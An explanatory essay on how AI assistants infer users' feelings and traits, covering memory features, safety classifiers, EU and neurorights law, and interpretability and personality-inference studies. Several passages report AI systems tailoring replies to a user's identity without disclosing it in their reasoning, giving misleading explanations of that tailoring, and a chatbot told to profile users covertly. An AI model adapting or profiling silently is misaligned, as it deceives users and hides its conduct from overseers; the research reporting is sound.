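# Legal and ethical limits on AI systems inferring users' mental states

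## What it means for an AI system to infer a mental state

A mental-state inference is a conclusion that a computer system reaches about what a person feels, believes, wants, intends or attends to, or about a longer-lasting condition such as depression, when the person has not stated it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude reach conclusions of this kind in the course of ordinary help. Suppose a user types:

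> Third night without sleep. Help me word this email to my manager so I don't lose the job.

The user has stated a fact about sleep, a task, and a wish to keep a job, but no feeling or illness. Most readers would still think the user is anxious and afraid of dismissal, and some would wonder about insomnia or a mood disorder. A language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, can reach the same conclusions because it has learned from a very large amount of human writing how people who write like this tend to feel. The message supports some of these conclusions much better than others. The user almost states the fear of dismissal. A mood disorder is a guess, because a newborn baby or building work next door would explain the three nights just as well.

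Much of the legal debate about inferring mental states developed around brain scanners and emotion-detecting cameras, but AI systems can also infer them from words. In *Mental data protection and the GDPR*, Ienca and Malgieri (2022) include written text, voice recordings and images of faces, along with brain signals, among the data from which a system can infer mental states. They also caution that current technology may detect that a person is afraid without revealing what the person is afraid of. With text, the reverse is often true, because a person may mention the object of their fear, such as their job, without saying that they are afraid, which the system then has to infer.

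### Six places where the conclusion can exist

The statement "the AI thinks the user is anxious" is imprecise because the conclusion can exist in six different places: the model's activations, its written reasoning, its reply, a separate classifier's score, a stored memory, and a record that someone else receives. It can exist in only one of these, and some last far longer than others.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Patterns among them can track an emotion that a message implies but never names. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports this finding for a model from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

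Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. In one test conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, a simulated user sent muddled technical jargon, and the model's reasoning listed "confusion or disorganized thinking" among the possible explanations. For the sleepless employee, a similar note might read "possible burnout, maybe insomnia". Telling a model to keep sensitive details out of its reasoning does not reliably work. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that models told to use placeholders for personal details still wrote at least one such detail into their reasoning between 19 and 78 percent of the time. Those models had been given the details, but there is little reason to expect that models would leave out details they inferred more reliably.

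The assistant may state its conclusion in the reply ("you sound exhausted and worried"). The conclusion may also influence the reply without being stated, for instance if the assistant leaves the sleepless nights out of the draft email.

A classifier is a small AI model that sorts text into categories, and a company can run one over conversations separately from the assistant. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, a classifier on Claude.ai scans conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk, and when it flags one, a banner appears with places to find help. The company's help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, attributes the banner to a separate detection system and says Anthropic would rather offer support when nobody needs it than miss a person who could use it. A system built this way is bound to flag people who are in no danger, so a flag is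 weak evidence that a particular person is at risk.

Stored memory is text about a user that an assistant keeps and reuses in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 such entries in data donated by ChatGPT users. For 96 percent of the entries, they detected no request from the user to remember anything. About 52 percent contained psychological information, according to labels assigned by another language model, and one recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over career decisions. ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a broad summary of the user, and OpenAI acknowledges on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary users can see leaves things out. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI also describes safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier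 warning signs that it creates separately from long-term memory. Switching memory off does not stop OpenAI's limited use of context for safety.

The sixth place is outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. If automated systems and then trained reviewers judge that the user may have discussed self-harm in a seriously worrying way, the nominated person receives that conclusion in a short notice, which gives the general reason but none of the chat. OpenAI accepts that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing. The message about the email would probably not trigger a notice. An advertiser, an insurer or an employer could also receive a conclusion about a user, under quite different arrangements.

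### Stated facts, passing states and diagnoses

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a model to help draft an email requesting sick leave. From that request, the model can infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health. In the paper's terms, a system that extracts only what the user stated, such as "has not slept for three nights", produces memory. If it uses that fact to conclude something the user did not state, such as "feels under pressure at work", it makes an inference.

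In practice, an assistant can save its own conclusions alongside facts the user stated. "Has a fear of failure" might be something the user confided or something ChatGPT inferred, and a reader cannot tell which from the entry alone. The 52 percent of entries that Dash and colleagues report as psychological therefore cannot all be counted as inferences. They also found that 84 percent of all entries rested directly on what the user had written. Even if all the remaining entries were psychological, more than two thirds of the psychological entries would still have rested on the users' own words.

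Conclusions also differ in how long a period they cover. "Anxious tonight" describes a passing state, while "an anxious person" describes a lasting trait, for which one message is weak evidence. "Has an anxiety disorder" is a diagnosis, which requires a clinical assessment and cannot be made from an email request. A system can easily infer a lasting trait from a passing state. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues objected that the software had treated a single request as an ongoing pattern of behaviour.

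A user's report of lost sleep can point to different mental states. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. OpenAI presents this as a form of mental distress other than acute self-harm, its initial focus. The employee with the email has gone without sleep for longer but shows no elation, so the lost sleep suggests worry instead. An assistant can notice either kind of distress without naming a disorder, and Anthropic says it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat medical conditions.

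### Why a ban on all inference would make no sense

Intentions are mental states too, and nobody can answer a request without inferring one. The employee has not said whether the email should apologise for poor work, ask for leave or explain an absence. Nor is it clear whether the manager should be told about the sleepless nights. An assistant can ask, but it needs some idea of what the user is trying to do to know which questions are worth asking. If a rule forbade it to infer anything the user had not stated, the assistant could do little more than correct spelling.

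A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a vast collection of text. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that representing people's emotions probably helps with this, because a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. If they are right, a model develops the capacity to infer feelings as it learns to predict language. A developer could not simply leave that capacity out, but could still decide what the assistant does with it.

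A total ban on inferring mental states would also rule out conclusions that many people want an assistant to reach. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress. People can disagree about whether a company should do this and how far it should go, but their disagreement is about particular conclusions and what happens to them.

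A workable rule therefore needs a threshold. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) proposes one with three conditions. First, a technical process must produce or shape a representation, such as a score, label or profile. Second, somebody must present that representation, or a system must treat it, as evidence about how a person thinks or feels. Third, the representation must be linkable to an identifiable person. Ordinary next-word prediction does not meet this threshold, and neither does a spelling assistant unless its record of a user's writing becomes a depression profile.

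It is harder to say whether a tactful reply involves inferring a mental state. Horiuchi allows that a fleeting output can count as an inference if it guides an immediate action, and an assistant that softens its tone because the user seems anxious arguably meets that condition. The duties in such low-stakes cases are light: notice, a limited purpose, easy deletion, and no transfer to others by default. The person should also be able to stop the inference without losing an unrelated service. This last duty is simple to apply to a mood-tracking feature, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a conclusion that arises in the model's activations while it reads the message.

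### What the law attaches to

Law can regulate the input to an inference, the conclusion or the use of that conclusion. Horiuchi proposes separate duties for each stage, which accumulate as a system moves from one to the next. In the example, the input is the typed message, and the conclusion might be "afraid of dismissal". The use might be a gentler reply, a helpline banner, an advertisement for sleeping pills or a decision about the user's job.

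The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whatever technology produces it. It sets stricter rules for some data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sex life. It also regulates profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Ienca and Malgieri treat information that reveals a mental illness as health data but find it difficult to apply the stricter rules to ordinary emotions that a system infers from text. On their reading, the inference "has a mood disorder" would receive more protection than "is worried", even if a system drew both from the same text.

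The EU AI Act prohibits some AI practices and imposes duties on others. Its rules on emotion recognition cover systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice.

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights meant to protect the brain and mind from being read or altered by technology. The American state laws and the Chilean constitutional provision that Horiuchi examines centre on brain activity or neural data (data from measurements of the nervous system). California's statute expressly excludes information that a company infers from other sources.

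The same conclusion can fall under different legal rules depending on whether an employee types a message, dictates it, or wears a headset that measures brain activity. Horiuchi gives the example of a job applicant whose score labels them emotionally unstable. The score may come from a wearable device that records neural signals or from the applicant's writing and old online posts. In both cases, the employer sees the same label and the applicant could be denied the job.

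### Two ways to do harm

A wrong inference can do harm if someone believes it. Suppose an assistant stores "possible mood disorder" about a user whose sleepless nights were caused by a newborn baby. Months later the user complains about their manager, and the assistant treats the complaint as a symptom. If the note reaches an insurer or an employer, the user has to dispute it, often with only their own account as evidence. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* asks whether it is fair to give an inference from brain data more authority than a person's own report. The concern applies at least as much to an inference from two sentences of text.

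A correct conclusion can also do harm, and greater accuracy makes this harm worse. If the manager learns that the employee is afraid of losing the job, the manager knows how little the employee will dare to refuse. A seller who learns that someone is awake and desperate for the third night running knows when to make an offer. Horiuchi calls harm from wrong conclusions the error pathway and harm from correct ones the success pathway. Horiuchi points out that better validation cannot make a covert inference acceptable, nor can privacy controls fix a classifier that does not work.

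Users object to some accurate inferences as well as inaccurate ones. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that software had drawn from their own chat histories and collected ratings of 215 of them. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. They were usually more curious than upset, and their average comfort rating was about 4 out of 5. Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside applications that act on the user's behalf. The sample is small and includes only regular ChatGPT users. The ratings also record how people felt about a conclusion on a screen before anyone had acted on it, so they are weak evidence of how often accurate or inaccurate inferences cause harm.

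The example of the employee's email leaves three questions. Which of the conclusions a system might draw from the email does the law cover? Which of them disappear, and can the user rely on a promise that they will? Which should an assistant refuse to draw, even when it could and the law would allow it?

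## Experiments on what a language model represents about its user

Anyone with access to a stored memory or a notice to a relative can read what it records about the user, because both are text. A model's activations are much harder to check. When the model processes the sleepless employee's message, each layer represents each word or word fragment as a list of several thousand numbers, none of which is labeled "anxious". Researchers have had to build tools to find out whether these lists contain estimates of the user, and further tools to find out whether those estimates change the reply.

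### How a linear probe works

The commonest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects conversations with known labels, say "stressed" and "not stressed", runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer at one position in the text, often the last. Call that list of numbers $h$. The probe consists of a list of weights $w$, one for each number in $h$, and a constant $b$. It computes

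$$p(\text{stressed}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the language model itself stays as it was. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that played no part in the training.

The probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of the model's activations. A weighted sum can do very little computation of its own, so if it detects that a user is stressed, the activations must already contain that information in an accessible form. A large network might compute the answer itself, so its success would reveal little about the model under study. The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. In a technique called steering, a researcher can push the activations along that direction while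 the model is running and watch whether the model's answers change.

### Reading the user or reading the words

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) trained probes of this kind on Meta's chatbot model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes identified a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. The researchers used the probes in a prototype dashboard that showed people the chatbot's internal estimate of them and gave them some control over it. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues reported similar directions in several other chatbots.

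The 2024 accuracies suggest that the model forms a picture of its user, but Viégas (2024) raised a doubt about the team's own result in slides for a colloquium that year. If someone types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. It might be picking up on the model's estimate of the person, or only on the tendency of the word "Rolls-Royce" to occur near other words about money.

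In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg argues that nobody can interpret a probe's score without knowing how well a much simpler method would do on the same data. For the Llama-2 probes, the simpler method was a classifier that received only counts of single words, word pairs and short strings of letters from each conversation. It did about as well as the probes without access to the model's activations or to any pretrained model.

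| Attribute | Probe of Chen and colleagues | Wording-only classifier of Garg | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

All four probe scores fall within the classifier's margin of error. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes for steering, which read the activations at the end of the user's message. Each of these scored slightly below the classifier.

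GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, not real users, wrote the conversations by role-playing people with a given attribute, and they made the attribute plain in what those people typed. The classifier did as well from the user's turns alone as from the whole conversation. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's role-play and tested it on Llama-2's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's style of playing, for example, a teenager.

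Garg expresses a probe's achievement as a share of the room that the simpler method leaves:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the simple classifier's score, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, here set to 1. The result is 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education. Neither figure means much, because a floor of 0.92 or 0.97 leaves a probe almost no room to do better. The accuracies therefore cannot establish whether Llama-2 has a model of its user. Garg says this explicitly and notes that a proper test would need conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away.

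The same method does not account for every probing result. Other researchers had trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements using comparisons of numbers, then tested it on Spanish–English translations. The probe scored 0.97 on the translations, while Garg's wording-only classifier scored 0.49, about chance. Vocabulary cannot easily explain why a probe works on such different material.

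Garg's objection also applies only to reading information from a model with a probe. It does not address whether the model uses that information, which requires an intervention to test.

### From readable to used

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, started with a change in a model's behaviour and looked for what corresponded to it inside the model. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations that matched in topic, turn by turn. In each pair, one conversation hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a festival or using slang, and the other contained neutral filler. Neither conversation named the attribute, and both ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

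They then measured how far apart the model's activations were in the two conversations, in the layers that carried the effect of the hints:

$$s = \frac{\lVert A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{query alone}} \rVert}$$

Where hints clearly changed the film recommendations, larger internal differences correlated with larger changes in the list, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Hints that a user was white had no significant effect in any of the five models, and the correlation for those hints was weak or impossible to compute. In three of the models, the team also removed the internal direction corresponding to a hint while the model was writing. This could suppress the change in recommendations, often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics, which occasionally made the stereotyping worse. Removing one attribute's influence while leaving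 another's intact worked only for some models and attributes.

This result is better evidence than a probe score because it links a difference inside the model to something a user would receive. But the evidence is narrow. The models were small by current standards (7 to 14 billion parameters), another model wrote the conversations, and the hints concerned who the user was. A user's tiredness might also affect which films they get, but the experiment did not test that.

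### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues describe a method that includes moods and attitudes and has a different target. They look for whatever the model would answer if asked about the user, whether or not the answer is true. They call these answers the model's beliefs, meaning only the probabilities it gives to each option.

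The procedure starts by collecting the answers. For each conversation $c$ and attribute $a$, the researchers put multiple-choice questions to the model with the conversation still in its input. One version of the question about emotion reads "Which best describes this user's apparent emotional baseline?" and offers six options, from "under pressure" to "unemotional tone". Models can favour an option because of its letter or its position, so the researchers rotate the order, vary the phrasing and average the results. This gives

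$$\mathbf{b}_a(c) \in \Delta^{|\mathcal{V}_a|-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}_a(c)$ is a list of probabilities that add up to one, with an entry for each possible value of the attribute. For the employee's email, the entry for "stressed" might be 0.7, with the remaining 0.3 spread over the other five values. No person labels the user at any stage.

Next comes compression. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, processes the conversation alone, without any question about the user. The researchers take its activations $\mathbf{h}_T$ at one layer and the last position, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ reduces them to 128:

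$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}(c) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_T(c)$$

A second frozen copy, the student, receives only the question and never the conversation. Another matrix, $\mathbf{B}$, expands the 128 numbers to full size and adds them to the student's activations:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_S = \mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}(c)$$

The student then answers the question, which produces its own list of probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c)$. Training adjusts $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$, and nothing else, to make the student's answers match the original ones on average over conversations and attributes:

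$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \mathbf{b}_a(c) \,\|\, \hat{\mathbf{b}}_a(c) \right) \right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The student is not given the employee's message, so it can learn only from the 128 numbers that this user seems stressed.

Holmov and colleagues studied what three models represent about their users, using about 58,000 conversations: some 27,000 from real users of a chatbot and 31,000 adversarial prompts from a safety dataset. They chose 13 attributes, five of them social and demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight concerned the user's attitudes and manner, including trust in AI, intent, whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation, and perceived emotional state.

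Probes read the model's answers from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations, scoring within four points on a hundred-point scale. However, the comparison has the gap that Garg identified, because the paper compares its probes with random vectors, a very weak baseline, and reports no results for a classifier given only the text. Such a classifier might also predict many of the model's answers.

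The stronger evidence comes from editing the model's activations. To change an answer, for example from "neutral" to "stressed", the researchers averaged the 128 numbers over conversations that had produced each answer, took the difference between the averages and injected it through $\mathbf{B}$. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the same difference computed on the full activations, and with a random change of the same size. For each method, they counted how often the model's answer flipped at the strength that worked best.

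| Model | Through the 128 numbers | Ordinary steering | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The result is strong for Llama and more modest for the other two. Qwen's answers flipped more than a quarter of the time even when the researchers pushed its activations in random directions, so some of its flips happen because the model is easy to disturb.

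The edit also affects attributes it was not meant to change. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average, which is more often than ordinary steering flipped the attribute it targeted. Someone who uses the method to make the model represent a user as "stressed" may also change the income or education the model attributes to that user. Some of this spillover could reflect associations the model has learned, and some could come from the method's imprecision, but the experiment does not separate the two.

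The team also trained probes on prompts that stated an attribute outright, such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. This set-up represented the earlier approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), which studied how stereotypes shape a model's answers over a conversation. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on the model's answers about users in natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Some of the drop may come from the change of target, since the first test checks what the prompt stated and the second checks what the model would answer. Still, a probe that works when users declare a low income may not work when the model has to infer it from how they talk, and this limitation also matters for mental states because most people who are worried about their jobs don't start by saying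 so.

### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, represents emotions. They listed 171 words for emotions and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

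The "nervous" vector activates when a user mentions a job interview tomorrow and keeps running through all the ways it could go wrong, and the "desperate" vector activates when a user mentions an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment. Vocabulary could explain much of this, but it is a poor explanation of another test, in which a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The researchers built the vectors from stories, not from information about dangerous doses, so that knowledge had to come from the model.

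The Tylenol case also shows how easy it is to misread an emotion vector. The user is cheerful, but the "terrified" vector is active because the situation is dangerous, which the user has not noticed. Anyone who took that activity as a measure of the user's mood would conclude the opposite of what the message expressed. Similarly, if the "afraid" vector is active on the employee's email, it might reflect the employee's fear or the seriousness of losing a job.

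Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's. They wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, such as a message from someone whose boss has just fired them after fifteen years. They recorded the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the last position before the assistant's reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, and the second set predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (0.87) than the first (0.59). Eight prompts is a small sample, but a larger experiment with dialogues gave a more detailed answer. The researchers assigned an emotion to each speaker independently and looked for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's.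 Both sets worked the same way when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The model distinguishes the user's emotion from the assistant's, but it apparently has no representation used only for the user. It represents the employee much as it would a character in a story.

The vectors also mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting signal that would mark a speaker as sad even while the speaker discussed something else. They trained a linear probe on scenarios in which characters hid their feelings or talked about other topics. On held-out examples, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39 and 83 percent of the time, far above chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably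 learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting estimate exists, they think the model either stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect or looks it up again from earlier parts of the conversation when needed. In the second case, the model would infer the employee's anxiety from their message each time it became relevant, without keeping a standing record of it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that intervening on emotion vectors changed the assistant's stated preferences and some of its misbehaviour. Those interventions concern the emotions that drive the assistant's own conduct, so they are only indirect evidence that its estimate of the user's mood affects its replies.

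A smaller study shows that a model can depend little on information that a probe can read from it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models. A probe given only a tweet's scores on those eight directions could tell positive from negative about nine times in ten. The team then removed the directions and asked the models to classify the tweets. This lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than a random removal of similar size did. On film reviews the extra loss was about half a point and was not statistically significant.

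### Adapting without saying so

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model's written reasoning would reveal any effect of its estimates of the user on its replies. They used recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can place the user's email address in the model's input. They invented accounts for 280 identities: well-known AI researchers, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Under each identity, they gave the model the same tasks, all unrelated to who was asking.

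For the well-known AI researchers, the model's average confidence that it would act as it had just said it would was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its average mark for other answers was 0.11 points lower out of 10. The drop in confidence was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. A language model that judged the reasoning found an explicit mention of the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 percent). That figure may be too low, because only a summary of these models' reasoning was available.

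In a repeat of the comparison on 24 models from several developers, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning traces. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 percent, although their behaviour still shifted with the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among newer models, mentioning the user in 63 percent of traces.

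These experiments gave the model the user's name or email address, so they show that models adapt to an identity they recognise without saying so. They do not show that models silently adapt to a user's mood. It would be surprising if they didn't, since reading a mood from a message is, if anything, more ordinary than recognising a researcher from an email address, but this is only an argument from plausibility.

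Asking a model what it has inferred about its user is unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did not admit to tailoring their answers and gave misleading explanations instead. But a model that doesn't mention an estimate isn't necessarily concealing it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, the activations of the small model Llama-3.2-3B encoded the user's age, but the model was poor at stating the age when asked and at acting on it. Steering its activations towards the correct age group improved both.

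### Moods, beliefs and the undecoded activation

The evidence is strongest for demographics, because Yan and colleagues could trace a hint from the conversation through the activations to the list of films. The evidence for moods is more fragmentary. Claude's activations track emotions that a message only implies, and Belief Self-Distillation can change what smaller models answer about a user's state and attitudes. Averaged over its three models, the eight attributes related to attitude and manner flipped 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the five social and demographic ones. This does not establish that moods are easier to rewrite than demographics, because the attributes differ in how many values they can take. Trust in AI and tolerance of its mistakes, which flipped almost every time, have two possible values each, whereas continent, which flipped least often in two of the models,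 has six. The averages also don't show how often emotional state flipped.

The experiments reveal very little about what a user believes. Political orientation and trust in AI are broad attitudes. None of these studies probed for beliefs with specific content, such as the employee's belief that the manager is looking for an excuse or that one more mistake will mean dismissal. Researchers have to specify the possible answers before they can use a probe. Someone with access to the right model's activations could probably extract "stressed" from the employee's email, but would have to think of a more specific belief before testing for it.

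Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes they chose to ask about shaped the representation they found. This dependence is the best argument against calling an undecoded activation a conclusion. A probe trained on labels for depression would return a score for the employee's email even if the model never used the information behind that score. The email also contains everything a reader needs to guess that its author is anxious, but nobody would call the email a conclusion about its author. On this view, the inference happens when somebody applies the decoder, and the person who built the decoder is responsible for the inference.

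The argument fails where the activation already changes what the model does. In the film experiment, the internal difference accompanied different recommendations, and removing it could bring them back towards those a neutral user would have received. The user got different films without anyone decoding the activations. A representation of mood that worked this way would seem to meet Horiuchi's threshold for a mental-state inference, provided it could be linked to an identifiable person. Whether activations are personal data under the GDPR depends on the regulation's own definitions.

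Whether a model uses an estimate is therefore a better test than whether a probe can read it. At least until somebody builds the probe, this test excludes a lot of information that could be extracted from activations but that the model never acts on. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could misuse their method to profile users, and say nobody should use the extracted vectors to make decisions about individuals. The test includes estimates that no human has ever read, if they change a reply. It is also hard to apply. Yan and colleagues needed open access to the models, 50 matched pairs of conversations for each kind of hint, and the ability to edit activations while the model was writing. The employee has only one email and one draft reply, and so cannot know what the draft would have said without the line about the third night.

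## Studies that guess personality and depression from messages

Even a wrong estimate of a user can change an assistant's reply. To check these estimates, researchers need an independent measure of the person, and they nearly always use a questionnaire. Participants rate statements about themselves, a model scores something they wrote or said, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores.

Most of these studies concern personality, which psychologists typically measure using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). These traits are lasting, so inferring them accurately wouldn't show that a model can recognise a passing mood such as "anxious tonight". But a company that wanted to profile the sleepless employee would probably still want to know how neurotic they are.

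### What a correlation of .29 means for one person

Peters and Matz (2023) reported an early test on Facebook data in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models had no special training for the task. On average, their scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at .29.

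A correlation of 0 means that the model's scores do not help predict the participants' scores, and 1 means that they predict them perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation between people that the model's scores account for, which here is .29², or about 8 percent.

For a single person, it is easier to ask whether the model puts them on the correct side of the average. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at $r$, the chance of this is

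$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = .29$, the model has a 59 percent chance of placing someone on the correct side of average, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Of every 100 people it rates as more neurotic than average, about 41 would score below average on their own answers. Nobody should make a decision about the employee on that basis. An advertiser choosing between two messages for a million people might still find the model useful, because the advertiser doesn't need to be right about any particular person.

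### Interviews, guided chats and ordinary requests

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found that language models inferred personality poorly even from people talking at length about their lives, which might be expected to reveal more than short, public Facebook posts. The study used interviews with 518 American adults about stressful and emotional experiences, and compared the models' ratings with a ten-item Big Five questionnaire that the participants had filled in during the same session. The best correlation for any trait was .25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, and the best for any single questionnaire item was .27, for "tends to be lazy". Versions of Llama and DeepSeek did worse, and some of the correlations were negative. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same trait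 scores each time, so an assistant's judgment of a user can be wrong even if it is very consistent.

Guided conversation works better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short chats with each participant, on questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. The resulting scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at between .38 and .58, depending on the trait. Only 33 people took part, so the true correlation behind the lowest figure could plausibly be anywhere from .04 to .64. Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as about equally accurate, around 4 out of 5, although the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People can evidently find a profile accurate even when it disagrees with their own questionnaire answers.

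*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) describes an experiment with 566 Americans that separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the model. Every participant talked with a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 turns, and the researchers varied only the instructions given to the chatbot and to the participants. GPT-4 then scored every transcript, and the researchers compared its scores with the results of a 60-item questionnaire. The chatbot's instructions made a large difference to how closely the two matched, while the participants' instructions made little.

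| Chatbot's instructions | Mean correlation | Variation accounted for | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the user's personality | .443 | 20% | 65% |
| Get to know the user | .218 | 5% | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .117 | 1% | 54% |

The employee's request for help with an email belongs in the bottom row, where GPT-4 did barely better than chance. A developer could move it to the top row by having the assistant ask the right questions, and the user might not notice. The chatbot in the top row had instructions to "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them", and participants found these conversations about as natural and pleasant as those in the middle row. Anyone investigating whether a company profiles its users should therefore examine the questions its assistant asks as well as the data the company stores.

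Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort users into three groups on each personality trait. It did better than chance in multiple cases, though not all. For extraversion, its accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44 percent above the baseline. This gain is relative, so if the baseline were one in three, the classifier would be right slightly less than half the time. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 60 percent for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. With three equal groups, guessing would be right a third of the time. Even at its best, the classifier was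 wrong about two people in five.

### Where the results are better

The interview team got much higher figures after training a model on the task. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and the participants' questionnaire scores, then tested it on the remaining fifth. The correlation was .72 for conscientiousness, enough to put about three in four people on the correct side of the average. It was .63 for agreeableness and slightly below zero for openness.

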